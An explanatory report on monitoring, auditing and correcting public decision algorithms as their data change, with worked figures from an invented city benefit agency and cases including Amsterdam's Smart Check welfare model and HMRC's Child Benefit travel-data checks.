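# Monitoring, correcting and auditing decision algorithms as their data change

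## How decision algorithms work and why their results change

A decision algorithm is a procedure, now nearly always software, that an organisation uses to make decisions about people or to help its staff make them. Benefit agencies use these algorithms to choose whom to investigate, banks to choose whom to lend to, and hospitals to rank patients. Some consist of a formula that an official wrote. Others contain a *model*, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases. Both kinds can work acceptably at launch and badly a year later, even if nobody has altered them, because the data they receive have changed.

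The model is only one part of what produces a decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, distinguishes the model from the larger system that makes it useful, which includes data sources, software and staff. A *decision system* is therefore a model together with its data pipeline (the software that gathers and prepares the data), its decision rule and the people who act on its output. A hand-written formula or a simple comparison of two databases can take the place of the model. Naveed and colleagues point out that faults in such a system are often silent, meaning that the software keeps running and returns technically valid answers while those answers get worse.

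### From a file to an effect on a person

A decision algorithm can use arithmetic to turn a person's file into a score. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the formula for a simple real example, a Dutch risk profile for student grants. The profile added two factors that depended on the student's age and distance from the parents' home, then multiplied the sum by a factor for the type of education. If the sum is 70, a student at the lowest levels of vocational education, where the education factor is 1.2, scores 84 and is in the "very high risk" band, which starts at 80. A student of the same age and at the same distance in higher professional education, where the factor is 1.0, scores 70 and is one band lower.

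A fitted model works in much the same way, but its weights are calculated from data rather than chosen by hand. Amsterdam tried one in 2023 on applications for welfare. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model's code and results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model combined 15 data items into a score, and an application that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation. This cut-off is the decision rule, which turns a score into a decision. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, in a different department, made the final decision.

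A flag was not a refusal, but it meant that investigators in Amsterdam could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The British Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, describes a model whose flags have milder consequences. It estimates the probability of fraud when someone asks for an early benefit payment. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent them. When the employee approves a request, the median extra wait is one day.

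HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, chose a much harsher rule for Child Benefit. In 2025 it used Home Office travel data to find claimants who might have left the country, and suspended payments to 23,794 of them before asking for proof of residence. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of those claims as eligible, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the United Kingdom's public spending auditor.

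### Why the truth arrives late, or never

The *outcome label* is what is later found to be true about a case, and the organisation uses it to judge whether the system's output, such as a flag, was right. The label can take a long time to arrive. A loan default shows only months after the lending decision, and confirmation of fraud may have to wait for a manual investigation or a customer's report (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). Sometimes no label ever arrives. If an agency pays a claim without investigating it, any error in it may go undetected. With Child Benefit, for example, HMRC could have no contact with a family between the claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday.

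Labels can also arrive in a misleading order. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had finished 93% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour, but only 10% of those that ended against the claimant. Among the cases closed by then, between 6% and 7% of claimants were ineligible. By April 2026, the share was 38%.

A label is somebody's finding, which may be wrong. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling of past cases was open to subjective interpretation. The Independent, in *DWP’s new bank account checking powers ‘must have risk of over-reach mitigated’* (2026), reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, and that finding them all would take about two years and a review of 200,000 cases. The standard of proof can also change. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated turned out to be ineligible, compared with 38% the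 following year. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office is more cautious, because HMRC had also moved an important check between the two stages, which makes the figures hard to compare.

### A city agency in figures

In this invented example, a city agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month, of which 600 contain a material error, meaning one large enough to change the payment. A model flags 1,000 applications for investigation, of which 300 contain a material error and 700 do not. The agency misses the other 300 errors. The *error rate* is the share of all applications the system gets wrong, counting both needless flags and missed errors. Here it is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

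That error rate can be misleading, because an agency that investigated nobody would have a lower one, 6%, while missing all 600 errors. The argument for the model is that the 1,000 applications it selects contain 300 errors, while 1,000 chosen at random would contain about 60. Whether finding the extra 240 justifies 700 needless investigations depends on how investigations affect people, which the error rate doesn't measure.

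The mistakes also fall unevenly:

| Group | Share of all cases | Cases a month | Share handled wrongly | Cases handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50% | 5,000 | 6% | 300 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Platform workers | 10% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Pensioners | 20% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

Platform workers, who find delivery or taxi work through apps, submit 10% of the applications but are affected by 30% of the mistakes.

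The agency could not draw up this table in an ordinary month, because it investigates only the applications the model flags and so cannot tell the 300 missed errors from correct payments. The figures in this example come from a trial month before launch, when staff investigated all 10,000 applications. The labelled files from that month are the agency's *reference data*, meaning labelled data from a period when performance was known and acceptable. Any difference between the data a system now receives and its reference data is a *distribution shift*.

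### Five ways for results to change

*Input drift* is a change in the mix of cases or in the recorded values of the inputs. Suppose a delivery company opens in the city, and platform workers rise from 10% to 20% of applicants while employees fall from 50% to 40%. The error rate within each group stays the same, but the overall error rate rises from 10% to 12.4%. The mix of cases in the training data can also be unrepresentative from the start. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

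*Concept drift* is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, the city council changes the rules on which business costs the self-employed may deduct. Self-employed applicants' files look the same as last year's, but the signs that used to indicate an error no longer do, and the share of these applicants whom the agency handles wrongly rises from 15% to 27%. The overall error rate is again 12.4%, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the agency has new applicants or an outdated model.

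A third possibility is a *pipeline fault*, a change in how an organisation records or processes facts that have not themselves changed. For example, the agency's new online form might ask for weekly income while the software still reads the answer as a monthly figure. HMRC had a less obvious fault. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous 12 months in HMRC's pilot, but over five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned this change, and the share of records that matched stayed about the same, so it noticed only after the rollout had begun. Among other effects, the longer window made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the supposed absence.

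The organisation may also make an *update*, which is any change to the model, its threshold or its processing after deployment. If the city agency lowers its threshold so that the model flags 1,500 applications instead of 1,000, and 380 of them are in error, it misses 80 fewer errors and carries out 420 more needless investigations. The error rate rises to 13.4% even though the applicants are the same. Staffing can force an update, as it did at HMRC. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing employment before they opened an enquiry, which removed 12% of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended.

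Finally, people may change their behaviour in response to the algorithm. Applicants to the city agency may hear that irregular earnings attract investigators and start reporting a smooth monthly average, honestly or not, so irregular earnings become a less useful signal. The Department for Work and Pensions notes in its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest ones from a particular group. This shows that people can manipulate the inputs, but not that anyone has adapted to that model in particular. The system's own decisions also change the data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how decisions determine which cases a model later observes and learns from, which is one form of feedback loop.

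When several of these changes happen at once, even a careful organisation may be unable to explain its results. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap largely closed on test cases. In the live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, and the number of investigations mostly rose when it was supposed to fall. Lighthouse Reports could attribute the excess wrong flags to a threshold that was too low, but found the reversal harder to explain. The model had fully replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

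### One fall in recorded income, two causes

Suppose that in a normal month 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 applications show no income and the other 9,000 show €1,000 each. The average is €900. One month 2,000 applications show no income, and the average drops to €800.

If 1,000 applicants have an recorded income of zero, a factory may have closed and left them without the wage they would have had. Or they may still earn their €1,000, but the link to the payroll register failed and the software recorded their missing incomes as zeros. The income column is identical in both cases, so no statistic on that column alone can distinguish them. But the agency should respond differently. After the closure, its applicants are poorer, and it should ask whether its model works for them. After the failed link, it has 1,000 files with false incomes, and it should repair the connection and possibly reverse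 decisions.

Leest and colleagues simulated this situation with data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. In one simulation, users really were less active; in the other, a failed link between tables set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The researchers then estimated the model's performance without labels, using a method that treats every shift in the data as a real change in behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the link had failed. Assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error in the second case, 0.09. The method did worse there because active users with a false zero do not behave like users with a true zero. A pipeline fault can therefore look like concept drift even when nothing in the world has changed, and telling the causes apart requires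 evidence from outside the affected column.

### Four questions, and the order of the work

An impact assessment is an estimate, made before a system affects anyone, of whom it could harm and how badly. In its assessment, HMRC expected to inconvenience less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients and to cause eligible people only a "small additional administrational burden". That forecast proved wrong after a later decision to send many of them a form with over 70 questions.

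Monitoring means checking whether the system is working as expected now. HMRC counted ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, but it did not directly measure claimants' experience. A rise in telephone calls alerted it to problems in October 2025. Neither good intentions nor tools guarantee effective monitoring. Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool evaluated monitoring in live production.

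Auditors check whether the evidence supports what an organisation believes about its system and whether the people in charge followed proper procedure. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that no senior official had been responsible for the whole operation and that staff had moved the payroll check without a formal assessment of the risks. Correcting a system involves deciding what has to change in the system and for the people it has already affected. HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check and, by mid-November, had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

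The city agency orders its work so that each step has what it needs. It first turns its impact assessment into quantities it can measure, since it cannot watch for a harm it has not defined. Then it sets up records and investigates some randomly chosen applications, because without them it cannot detect the 300 missed errors. Before launch, it tests how much change in the data the system can tolerate, so that it knows which changes should trigger an alarm. Once the system is running, the agency monitors the incoming data, which are available immediately, and the error rate, which it can calculate only when labels arrive. If either changes, it looks for the cause before repairing anything and reviews the decisions already made. It can safely let the system learn from new cases only once all this is in place. Each update then requires a new audit, and an independent reviewer, who neither built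 nor runs the system, can check the whole process using the records the agency began to keep at the start.

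## Turning an impact assessment into measurements

An organisation usually carries out an *algorithmic impact assessment* by answering a list of questions, including what it will do to prevent the harms it foresees. Most of the answers are sentences, such as "the system may delay payments to some eligible applicants". That could describe a system that delays ten people's payments by a day or one that leaves thousands unpaid for months. To tell the difference, the organisation needs to regularly measure how many eligible applicants are paid late and by how long.

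### Canada's questionnaire

Canada made these assessments compulsory early, through a binding directive on automated decisions that the federal government issued in 2019. Federal departments must still complete an assessment under it (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, *Canada Trends and Developments*, 2026). The current questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dates from October 2025. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the measures it has taken to reduce risk, worth up to 75. The questions about data are worth the most risk points (55), followed by those about impact (52), which cover people's rights, health and income and how easily the department could reverse a decision.

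The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels: little or no impact (Level I, up to 25%), moderate (Level II, 26% to 50%), high (Level III, 51% to 75%) and very high (Level IV, above 75%). A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, is therefore at Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (60 of 75) may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction would reduce the 90 points to 76.5, or 45%, so the 60th mitigation point is enough to move this system from Level III to Level II.

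A system's impact level determines the department's duties. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level II system may make decisions without direct human involvement, while at Level III a person must make the final decision. At least one qualified expert must review a Level II or III system, and at least two must review a Level IV system.

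The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by Button, a firm that helps governments with these assessments. Button adds that deputy ministers must personally authorise Level II systems as well as Level III ones. The 2023 text did not require their approval at Level II.

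### Duties in Europe and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The requirement also applies to banks that use AI to score people's credit and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, including for how long and how often. It must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if a harm occurs, including how those affected can complain.

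The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, July 2026). The assessments under Article 27 begin on 2 December 2027, according to Rijo in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026).

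Rijo writes about a method that Alessandro Mantelero, an outside expert, wrote for the European Commission's research directorate. The method is advice for researchers who apply for EU funding and "does not constitute official EU guidance", though Mantelero aligned it with the Act. The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair. The assessor doesn't use numerical scores and may not average the ratings for different rights.

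That ban on averaging addresses a weakness in adding up points. Under Canada's scoring, a system with all 52 impact points and none anywhere else would score 31%, a "moderate" impact. A real system is unlikely to have such a profile, but the example shows how low scores elsewhere can mask a serious effect on people. Canada's total has a practical advantage, though, because a single number can trigger a fixed list of duties, whereas somebody has to decide what follows from a set of separate ratings.

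American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it for adverse effects. The assessment must include the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and a plan for reassessment.

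Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in 2026 that it expects employers to review automated recruitment tools for bias regularly. An employer could start by measuring the share of applicants from each group that its tool rejects. This shows whether the tool rejects some groups more often, but not whether the difference is justified, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job.

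### From a sentence to a running check

The invented city agency's assessment contains two sentences about harm: "Some applicants may face an unnecessary investigation" and "Investigations may delay payments". The agency has to settle seven things to turn each sentence into a check.

| | Needless investigations | Payment delays |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Investigation of an application with no material error | A long wait for money or a refusal |
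| People affected | Applicants with no material error, by group | Everyone the model flags |
| Measure | Needless investigations as a share of the group's applications | Share of flagged applicants with no decision after 42 days |
| Baseline | Platform workers 24%, pensioners 3% | 12% |
| Tolerance | 3 percentage points for platform workers, 1 for pensioners | 3 percentage points |
| Frequency | Monthly, once nearly all investigations have closed | Weekly, over the latest four weeks of cases |
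| Who must act | Head of benefits | Head of investigations |

The measure takes the most thought, because the same investigations can look fair or unfair depending on what the agency divides them by. In the trial month, the model's 1,000 flags and the 700 needless ones among them fell as follows:

| Group | Applications | Flags | Needless flags | Share of applications | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
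| Employees | 5,000 | 300 | 200 | 4% | 67% |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 280 | 200 | 10% | 71% |
| Platform workers | 1,000 | 340 | 240 | 24% | 71% |
| Pensioners | 2,000 | 80 | 60 | 3% | 75% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 7% | 70% |

A platform worker who applies is eight times as likely as a pensioner to go through a needless investigation. The last column doesn't show this difference because it gives the share of flags that are wrong, which is about seven in ten for every group and slightly higher for pensioners. That share matters to an investigator, who needs to know how reliable a flag is. The agency's sentence was about what happens to applicants, so the measure that fits it divides needless investigations by applications.

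The 24% baseline comes from that trial month. Comparing later rates with it can show when platform workers are worse off than they were at launch, but not whether 24% was too high to begin with. The agency has to decide that before launch, ideally after measuring how often its staff needlessly investigated platform workers under the old procedure.

The trial month can't be used to measure payment delays, because staff investigated all 10,000 applications and every applicant had to wait. The agency instead takes the 12% from records of the previous year, when staff picked about 1,000 applications a month by hand for investigation.

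The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for chance. If the true rate for platform workers stays at 24%, the rate among 1,000 applications will still vary from month to month, with a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000), or about 1.35 percentage points. With a tolerance of one point, the agency would get a false alarm in almost one month out of four. With three points, it would get a false alarm about every six years. But three points would be too loose for pensioners, because their needless investigations could double from 60 to 120 a month before anyone had to act. Their rate varies much less by chance, so the agency can use a tolerance of one point for them.

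A percentage can also stay within its tolerance while more people are harmed. If the number of platform workers who apply each month rises from 1,000 to 2,000 and 24% of them are still investigated needlessly, the count rises from 240 to 480 people a month. The agency therefore reports this count next to the percentage.

The agency can count needless investigations in ordinary months, but it needs random checks to estimate missed errors. An investigation counts as needless only once it has closed without a material error, so an early count would be too low and would make the model look better than it is. The monthly figure therefore covers applications from about three months earlier.

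Delays can be measured sooner, because an applicant who has no decision on day 43 counts as delayed that day, whatever the investigators eventually find. The agency includes open cases because measuring only completed ones would leave out the people still waiting. It also avoids using the median wait, because a backlog among the slowest cases doesn't change it. If the number of flagged applicants waiting more than 42 days rose from 120 to 240 out of 1,000, the median could stay the same.

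The last row of the first table lists people who can act on the result. The head of investigations can move staff to old cases. If that fails, the head of benefits can raise the model's threshold so that fewer applications reach the investigators, but more errors will then be missed. A data analyst who receives the alert but controls neither the staff nor the threshold can only forward it.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

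Careful measurement is wasted if the quantity measured doesn't represent what it is meant to. The best-known example is from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm whose scores helped hospitals choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically.

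The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care in the coming year as a measure of need. Sick people do use more care, but cost understated the needs of Black patients. A check on the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong, because they were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year, partly because they had poorer access to care.

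The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of a better target by training new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled their share, but the increase was much smaller than in the simulation, whose figures people often mistakenly quote as the effect of changing the target.

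The city agency could make the same mistake if it trained its model to predict which applications staff had sent for investigation in the past. The model might learn to imitate their suspicions, and the agency could report excellent accuracy while finding few material errors. A check on the target has to use a quantity that the model was not trained to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions.

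### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a fuller test of what assessment can achieve, because the city did most of what the guidance recommends. When it began designing the model in 2019, it wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and improve on the performance of its own staff. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

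The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI, and a quick scan of information security. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the council was never going to support the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system.

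The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the original model, and they point in different directions:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

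The model was harder on Dutch applicants on the third measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flags equals the share it flags multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 53.04% × 33.33%, or 17.68%. So as long as the model flags one group more often than another, the city can equalise the second measure or the third, but not both.

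Amsterdam chose the second measure, wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The invented city agency uses the same measure for the same reason.

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for anyone, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its existing procedure, which few organisations do. Its staff were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

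The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless the team corrected the bias, so it reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and warranting investigation. On the test cases, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and that gap widened.

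In 2023 the city ran a pilot in which the model screened all new applications, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was now biased against Dutch applicants and against women, whom it wrongly flagged 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and each was about as likely to find something as under the old procedure. The city shelved the project in November.

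No outsider has recalculated these figures from the individual files, which weakens the evidence. Privacy law prevented the city from handing the files over, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, which largely agree with the city's internal reports.

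Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had problems that no adjustment could fix. A threshold that was too low explains part of the pilot's failure, so the pilot can't settle whether he was right. It does show that a correction that works on old cases can fail on new ones. The impact assessments alone would not have revealed this. The city learned it within months because it had defined in advance what it wanted the model to achieve and then measured whether it did.

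### Whether assessments are more than paperwork

Critics usually complain that organisations fill in impact assessments, publish them and carry on as before. The design of Canada's questionnaire partly supports this complaint. Departments score their own systems and, as Button points out, nobody independently verifies the level. Departments also have a reason to want a lower level, since it brings fewer duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score, so on a question about risk, not knowing scores the same as the safest answer. A department that has never asked where its data came from could therefore end up at a lower level than one that asked and found a problem.

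Familiar forms can also narrow what people look for. Mantelero makes this criticism of data protection assessments, which European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. They are supposed to cover all of a person's rights, but he found that the people who complete them pay limited attention to anything except data protection.

A third problem is that documents can retain claims that later evidence contradicts. Amsterdam last changed its Algorithm Register entry for the model in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as better than an employee at deciding which applications to investigate, and as leading to fewer needless investigations. The city expected these benefits before the pilot, and the entry doesn't mention that the pilot contradicted those expectations.

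Measurement deals with much of this. If the city agency writes that needless investigations of platform workers will stay below 27% of their applications, anyone with the records can check whether they did. Measurement also makes ignorance harder to hide, because whoever fills in the table of checks has to enter a baseline or admit that there isn't one, and an empty cell is easier to notice than a vague sentence.

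But the agency still chooses what goes into the table, and a manager who wants no alarms can set the tolerance wide enough to prevent them. Amsterdam corrected the gap between nationalities, which it had decided to work on, while the gap for parents grew. The Participation Council objected to the city running such an experiment on people who depend on welfare, however evenly it distributed the mistakes. Better measurement could not have answered that objection. Elected politicians should decide whether such an experiment is acceptable before anyone discusses tolerances.

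Agencies need another way to find harms that nobody foresaw. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024), the Government of Canada proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff overrule a system, and use those records to correct it. The city agency could do the same at little cost. If 40 applicants complain in one month that investigators contacted their employers, and no row in the table covers that harm, the agency can add one.

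## Keeping records and checking a random sample of decisions

The city agency can run its checks only if it can find out, months later, what happened to a particular application. To avoid the trouble Amsterdam had reproducing old results, the agency keeps a *decision log*, in which its software records every application, whether or not anyone investigates it.

### What to store for each decision

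| Stored item | What the agency can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received, with the time | Tell a change in applicants from a fault in processing |
| Versions of the model and the data pipeline | Recalculate the score |
| Score | Check the recalculation and estimate the effect of another threshold |
| Threshold on that day | Explain why the model did or didn't flag the application |
| Reason for any investigation (flag, random check or tip-off) | Keep random checks apart from suspicions when estimating missed errors |
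| Staff decision, with a reason if they overruled the model | See how people use the output |
| Outcome, its date and how staff established it | Calculate error rates once the labels arrive |
| Complaint or appeal, and its result | Find unforeseen harms and correct wrong labels |

The first row is easy to get wrong, because the software usually converts the inputs before the model uses them. Suppose an applicant enters €250 a week on the new online form and the software reads it as €250 a month. If the agency stores only the converted figure, it sees only a very low income. If it also stores the original entry, it can calculate the true monthly income, €1,083, and rerun the same version of the model. The score might fall from 0.62 to 0.41, below a threshold of 0.58, which would mean a software fault had caused the investigation. For data from another organisation, such as a payroll register,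 the agency has to store both its query and the reply, since the register may have changed by the time anyone reviews the decision.

A version number is useful only while the agency still has the model and the code it refers to. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, describes giving every dataset and every training run a unique identifier, so that an organisation can trace how it produced a model. An agency that buys its model depends on the provider for part of this history.

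The log also has to cover what happens before and after the model runs. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the step where the model turns inputs into an output, and that none of the sources they reviewed covered an entire system. When an appeal changes an outcome, the agency adds the new finding to the log and keeps the old one, so that people can later work out what the agency knew when it made the original decision.

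### The logging duty in the AI Act

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The requirement takes effect with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for most systems.

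The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a benefit system, the article states what the logs are for but doesn't list what they must contain. It also doesn't mention outcomes or appeals, which staff often record in other software, so the city agency has to link those records to the logs itself.

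*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough even for compliance when people work with a high-risk system. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such records don't capture. If staff at the city agency drop 40 flags in a month, for example, the log must include their reasons to show whether they examined the files or were clearing a backlog.

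### Errors that leave no trace

Even a careful log lacks outcomes for the 9,000 applications a month that the model doesn't flag. If a new kind of error that the model can't detect doubles the number of missed errors from 300 to 600, the log will still show 1,000 flags and 300 confirmed errors.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its example was bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether they will return. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as *verification bias*, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors use one test to choose which patients get the definitive test, they can misjudge the first test's accuracy.

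Selective labels also make it hard to compare two systems. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company as a student. When a model and a loan officer disagreed, the company could tell which was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused loans had no repayment record.

The city agency would face the same problem in evaluating a replacement model. Suppose the new model also flags 1,000 applications, 800 of which the current model flags too, and the agency has found 260 errors among those 800. It doesn't know how many of the other 200 contain errors, so the new model could find anywhere from 260 to 460. The current model finds 300, so the agency can't tell which is better.

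Some methods try to narrow such ranges without extra investigations by using differences between decision-makers. In *contraction*, proposed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, since their outcomes are known. They count as detained the defendants the model rates riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) derives the conditions under which such differences give an exact answer or only a range. These methods are of little use to an agency that applies one model with one threshold to everybody.

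Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes are known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that doing this precisely requires the recorded facts to account for the link between selection and outcome, and cases of every kind to have some chance of selection. The first condition fails when an official acts on something not in the file, such as an applicant's manner. The second fails when selection uses a fixed threshold, because cases below it are never investigated.

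### Checking 200 files a month

In a *random check*, the agency draws 200 of the 9,000 unflagged applications by lot each month and investigates them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If six or seven of the 200 (about 3.3%) contain a material error, the agency can estimate that about 300 of the 9,000 do.

Another draw would have produced a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin of error is

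margin = 1.96 × N × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where N is the number of unflagged files, p the share in error and n the number of checks. With N = 9,000, p = 0.0333 and n = 200, the margin is 224, so the agency can say only that it misses somewhere between 76 and 524 errors a month. With 1,200 checks over six months, the margin on the monthly average falls to about 91. The square root makes precision expensive, since halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The formula is also rough when staff find only a handful of errors. For seven errors in 200 files, a method suited to small counts gives a lopsided range of about 130 to 640.

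A margin of error in percentage points can make a small estimate look more precise than it is. American federal guidelines of 2018 asked agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within three percentage points. The city agency's 200 checks give a narrower margin, 2.5 points, on the share of files in error, but that share is only 3.3%, so the margin is about three-quarters of the estimate.

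Pooling six months of checks can also hide a recent rise in errors. If missed errors jump from 300 to 600 in the sixth month, the six-month average rises only to 350, well within the margin. More generally, Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old audits, however many there are, can't establish today's risk unless the organisation assumes some limit on how fast the risk changes. Deng proposes setting that limit in advance and adding an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the agency's checks are six months old on average and it assumes that the error share rises by at most 0.2 points a month, it adds 1.2 points, or 108 files, to the upper end of its range. Changes in the model's scores can't show whether 0.2 is right, so somebody has to choose the figure and justify it.

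The draw needs a proper random number generator. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), AI agents told to pick about 1% of requests at random followed predictable rules, such as choosing request numbers divisible by 100. Mixing the randomly drawn files with flagged ones also helps, because investigators may check a file less carefully if they know it was drawn at random.

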